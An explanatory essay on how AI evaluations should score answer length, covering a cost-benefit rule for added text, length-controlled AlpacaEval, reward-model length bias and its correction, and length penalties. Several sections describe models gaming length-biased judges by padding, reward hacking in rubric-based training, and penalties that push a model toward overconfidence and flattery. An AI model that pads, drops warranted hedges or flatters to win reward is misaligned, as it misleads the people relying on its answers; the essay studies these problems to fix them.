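Extra text always takes time to read, and it can also be wrong or draw attention away from the main point. An added item should therefore lower an answer's score when its expected use to the reader is less than these costs:

p × b < t + e × h + d

Here p is the chance that the item helps the person who asked, b is how much it helps if it does, and t is the time it takes to read. The chance that it is wrong is e, the harm if it is wrong is h, and d is the loss from distraction, which includes making the main point harder to find or believe. The quantities b, t, h and d need a common unit, such as seconds of the reader's time. Nobody will measure all of these for every sentence, but rough guesses are often enough to decide whether an item belongs.

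This rule works like the adding rule, but with a penalty for each item. Unlike the averaging rule, it does not compare an item's quality with that of the rest of the answer. The rest of the answer still matters, because an item is less likely to help if another already meets the same need, and it may distract from the main point.

### Four requests

Suppose someone asks for one fact, the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit, and the assistant answers "212" and adds that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude. The addition takes three seconds to read. If one asker in 50 needs it and it saves that person a minute, it saves an average of 60 / 50 = 1.2 seconds per asker, which is less than the reading time, so it should lower the score slightly. If the person had mentioned cooking in Denver, it would be the most useful part of the answer. For questions like this, a developer could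 subtract points for every character beyond the minimal answer, as Borisov and colleagues do, but only if the answer is correct.

Suppose someone asks for a hotel near a station, and the assistant names the best one. Each hotel has a 20 percent chance of being full, independently of the others, and a usable alternative saves ten minutes of searching. Listing a second hotel then saves an expected 0.2 × 600 = 120 seconds. A third saves 24 seconds, a fourth about 5 and a fifth about 1. If each takes five seconds to read, the assistant should stop at three or four. With a longer list, the reader may also book a worse hotel when the best one has rooms.

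Someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks which medicines to avoid. The answer should list ibuprofen even if it already lists aspirin, because both raise the risk of bleeding and the reader might take either. If a serious bleed is as bad as losing 1,000 hours, a line that prevents one per 10,000 readers is worth six minutes of each reader's time. A reminder that everyone reacts differently to medicines has no such value. A long list may make the worst interactions seem milder, as listing minor side effects in drug advertisements did for the serious ones, but the assistant can put the worst interactions first instead of cutting the others.

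Someone learning to add fractions may need a second example and may need to read the main idea twice. Digressions also do a beginner more harm, because a beginner can't easily tell them from part of the method. So a grader could take points off a lesson for a paragraph on the history of fractions and add points for repeating a step.

### What the reader does with the items

Whether a score should add or average depends partly on how people will use the answer. Suppose an answer contains three items, worth 9, 6 and 6:

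| What the reader does | Value of the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uses each item separately | The sum, 21 | Medicines to avoid |
| Picks one without comparing them | The average, 7 | Hotels, for someone in a hurry |
| Compares them and takes the best | The best, 9, minus the time spent comparing | Hotels, for a careful reader |
| Needs all of them for one result | Little, if any item is missing or wrong | Steps in a lesson |

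Averaging is exactly right for a reader in a hurry, for whom cutting the two weaker hotels raises the expected value from 7 to 9. It is also closer to right when the reader needs one conclusion, such as whether to back up a laptop. A weak reason, even a true one, does harm if it makes the reader doubt a sound conclusion.

But a scoring rule that averaged all items would penalize useful ones. An answer with one warning worth 9 would drop to 7 if the assistant added a second warning worth 5. A model trained on such scores would learn to name only the most serious interaction. The same warning would raise the score of a poor answer and lower the score of an excellent one, although it protects the reader equally in both.

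Omission is a problem in medical answers. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that its base model, Kimi K2.6, lost points on HealthBench mostly by leaving out required content rather than by committing faults the rubrics penalize. This is partly because the rubrics mostly reward content. Training aimed at the omissions raised the model's score on the professional cases from 0.503 to 0.601, but the developers reversed it because some answers got much worse. They tried again after removing template boilerplate from the training examples and adding cleaner ones, trained for less time, and reached 0.634.

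### Length-adjusted win rates

In 2024, researchers introduced a way of correcting for length after the judging. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests, had GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. A model could win far more often just by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They first fitted this formula to the judge's choices:

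P(win) = σ(a + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + c × γ)

Here σ is the logistic function, as in the formula for raters' choices. The term a is the model's general strength against the baseline, ΔL is how much longer its answer is, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient φ is how strongly the judge's choice depends on length. The function tanh keeps the length term between −φ and φ, so very long answers do not dominate. The last term allows for the difficulty of the request, γ.

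The adjusted win rate leaves out the length term:

adjusted win rate = 100 × average of σ(a + c × γ)

For example, suppose a model wins 60 percent of the time on some request, φ is 0.5, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. σ gives 60 percent when its input is 0.405, and length contributes 0.5 × tanh(1) = 0.381 of that input. Removing the length term leaves 0.024, which corresponds to a win rate of about 51 percent.

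Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by telling models to be as concise or as detailed as possible:

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview (the baseline) | Unadjusted | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 preview (the baseline) | Adjusted | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Unadjusted | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Adjusted | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
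| Claude 2.1 | Unadjusted | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The adjustment nearly removed the effect of the instructions for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points when its answers went from concise to detailed. The adjustment may have missed some of the judge's bias, or Claude's detailed answers may have been better. Character counts aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

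Adjusted scores also agreed better with the rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers. The correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the p-value for the improvement was 0.07. The voters may also reward padding, so agreement with them doesn't show that the adjusted score measures usefulness.

The adjustment cancels the judge's estimated credit for length, but it does not penalize padding. A padded answer should get about the score it would have had at the baseline's length, but the decision rule requires a lower one. The method can also cancel credit that a longer answer deserved. Borisov and colleagues describe a 2024 paper in which Hu and colleagues argued that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Hu and colleagues matched the length of the reference answer to that of the tested answer instead of correcting the score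 afterward.

A developer could exploit a correction for length by cutting off a model's answers to requests it handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length and raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues guarded against this by limiting how large φ could become, so that the formula attributes poor performance to the model first.

Length adjustment, which changed the order of Yin and colleagues' two models, is still in use, and not only for pairwise comparisons. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports a length-adjusted rubric score for HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, because length can influence automated judges.

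### Subtracting for irrelevance and rating answers alone

A rubric can penalize padding with a negatively weighted criterion, such as "includes material that does not help the person who asked". The reward formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* allows negative weights. Suppose a rubric has five useful criteria worth 1 point each and a padding criterion with a weight of −2, so an answer earns 2 points for avoiding padding and the maximum is 7. A short answer that meets three useful criteria and avoids padding scores (3 + 2) / 7 = 0.71. A padded answer that meets four useful criteria scores 4 / 7 = 0.57.

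If the fourth criterion is advising the reader to call an ambulance, it should weigh more. A weight of 5 brings the total to 11, so the short answer scores 5 / 11 = 0.45 and the padded one scores 8 / 11 = 0.73. The rubric can then penalize padding without favoring an answer that leaves out the most important advice.

A yes-or-no criterion penalizes ten useless sentences no more than one, so it gives a model that usually fails it no incentive to pad less. Deducting a point for each useless passage would avoid this. The criterion should also exempt warnings, and the judge has to distinguish padding from mere length, which AI judges do not always do.

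Developers could also show each answer alone to a separate group of raters, because raters who compare two answers may give credit for whatever one has and the other lacks. If a padded answer wins in pairs but scores lower than the shorter one when each is shown alone, the extra text probably looks valuable only by comparison. But raters are less likely to notice a missing warning when they see only one answer, so when the two results disagree, the developer has to look at what the extra text contains.

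Rating each answer on its own takes more raters than comparing answers side by side, because people use rating scales differently. If a separate group rates each version, a study needs about 390 raters per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. An AI judge is cheaper, but its biases may differ from people's.

### Correcting the reward model

Another approach is to remove the bias from the reward model before training an assistant with it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, including some of the strongest available, and tested them for length bias on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

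A small language model solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one wrong solution. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution at two to three times its length, with more explanation and context but the same answer. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the rewritten ones 477. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher than the wrong one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by guessing.

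| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Concise correct, after correction | Verbose correct, before | Verbose correct, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

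DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favored longer solutions. It could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about the same length, but it picked the correct one 84 percent of the time when it was much longer. The four newer models favored shorter solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the correct solution 81 percent of the time when it was concise and 56 percent when it was verbose.

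Under the decision rule, a correct 477-word solution to a school math problem may deserve a lower score than a 171-word one, but it should still score higher than a wrong answer. The newer models therefore penalize wordiness too heavily, at least on these problems. Fein and colleagues think this may come from training on data that the models' developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

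The small model may also have introduced mistakes when it rewrote the solutions. The researchers describe checking the original solutions but mention no check of the rewritten ones. If rewriting made some of them wrong or confusing, a good reward model would have given them lower scores for that reason.

### How the correction works

Just before a reward model gives its score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over verbose correct solutions and over concise ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that stands for verbosity. They then removed that direction from the list:

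h′ = h − (p·h)p

The dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results, so p·h measures how strongly the model represents the answer as verbose. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights v, the correction changes it by −(p·h)(v·p). The correction therefore lowers the scores of verbose answers when v·p is positive, meaning the model rewards verbosity, and raises them when v·p is negative. This is how one method could correct both DeBERTa and the newer models.

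The correction reduced the newer models' gaps between concise and verbose solutions from 7.5–25 points to 3–6.4 points. Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement from 67.7 to 69.8 percent was not statistically significant. DeBERTa fell to slightly below chance on both kinds of solution, so the correction removed its preference for length but left it with almost no ability to judge the math.

The researchers also checked RewardBench2, a broader test of reward models. Average accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent, which they don't count as a meaningful loss because it is within their 5-point margin. That margin is generous, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points.

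On that benchmark, the newer models tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, and the correction left these correlations about the same or raised them slightly. So a reward model can favor length in general but penalize it in math. The corrected correlation reported for Skywork-Llama-8B is 0.305, which is outside its confidence interval of 0.256 to 0.298, so one of these figures must be wrong.

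### Choosing the best of 64 answers

In a test closer to practical use, each reward model chose among 64 answers to the same question. On unseen math problems, the correction raised the average rate of correct choices from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. The average for the four newer models stayed at 69.4 percent.

The pattern was similar for the AlpacaEval requests, for which the researchers built a new verbosity direction from the longest and shortest answers. They used length-adjusted win rates to compare the answers each model chose before and after the correction. The answers chosen after the correction won more than half the time for four of the five models. The average win rate was 51.1 percent, or 50.3 percent without DeBERTa's 54.4 percent. AllenAI-Llama-8B won only 46.2 percent, although its scores had become less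 dependent on length.

A rival correction by Huang and colleagues performed worse. It estimates how reward changes with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. This reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and all four newer models now favored shorter answers. On the math problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

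A global length correction can fail because some questions need longer answers than others. If hard questions get long answers and high rewards, length and reward will be correlated in the pooled data, even if length doesn't affect the reward among answers to the same question. Removing that correlation then creates a bias toward short answers.

### What length penalties cost

The simplest remedy is to subtract points for every word during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small assistant, with the reward

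R′ = R − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They trained four copies at each of three penalty levels, with λ equal to 0, 4 or 8. As the penalty rose:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with answers in the model's own words | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

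The penalty shortened answers by about 25 words on average, but the model became less accurate and more confident. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed both problems. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their starting levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

One likely reason for the confidence is that hedges add words and reward models already score hedged answers lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the five reward models chose a correct answer over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure." A length penalty adds to the pressure to drop the hedge, even when the hedge would have alerted the reader to check the answer. This does not explain the lost accuracy. The shorter answers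 may have left less room for working out the facts, but the experiment did not test that.

The penalty could also encourage flattery, because agreeing with someone takes fewer words than explaining what they did wrong. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, measured sycophancy did not change significantly.

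Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, in which removing one bias makes the assistant exploit another. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough to rule it out. They advise testing the trained model, or the answers that a corrected reward model selects, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness. This advice is sensible, but their own training result comes from one small assistant and one reward model. Applying the same size of penalty to every prompt is also crude.

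Developers can avoid one of these shortcuts by rewarding brevity only in correct answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested this on a small reasoning model. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a short answer earns another. If wrong answers can earn the second point, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both get 1, so training does little to favor the correct one. If only correct answers can earn it, the wrong answer gets 0 and the correct one still gets 1. Restricting the bonus this way improved accuracy and shortened outputs.

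This works where a computer can check the answer. For the list of drug interactions, a rubric could apply the same idea by penalizing padding only if the answer meets every essential criterion. An assistant then could not make up for a missing warning by being brief.

### Whether readers do better with shorter answers

Borisov and colleagues cite research that found users often prefer short answers to simple requests and more complex explanations for more complex events. In another study they cite, people who found a chatbot less mentally taxing viewed it more positively and were more willing to keep using it. These results support shorter answers to one-fact questions, but they concern what people like, not whether they understand the answer or make better decisions. The smokers who read two reasons to quit said they were more inclined to quit than those who read ten, but that doesn't show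 whether they did.

Researchers could test whether cutting padding helps by giving people the same advice with and without it, then measuring how long they took to act on the advice and whether they acted correctly. For the warfarin list, they could ask which of several painkillers are safe to take. If people who read the shorter list missed dangerous combinations more often, the text the researchers cut was not padding.
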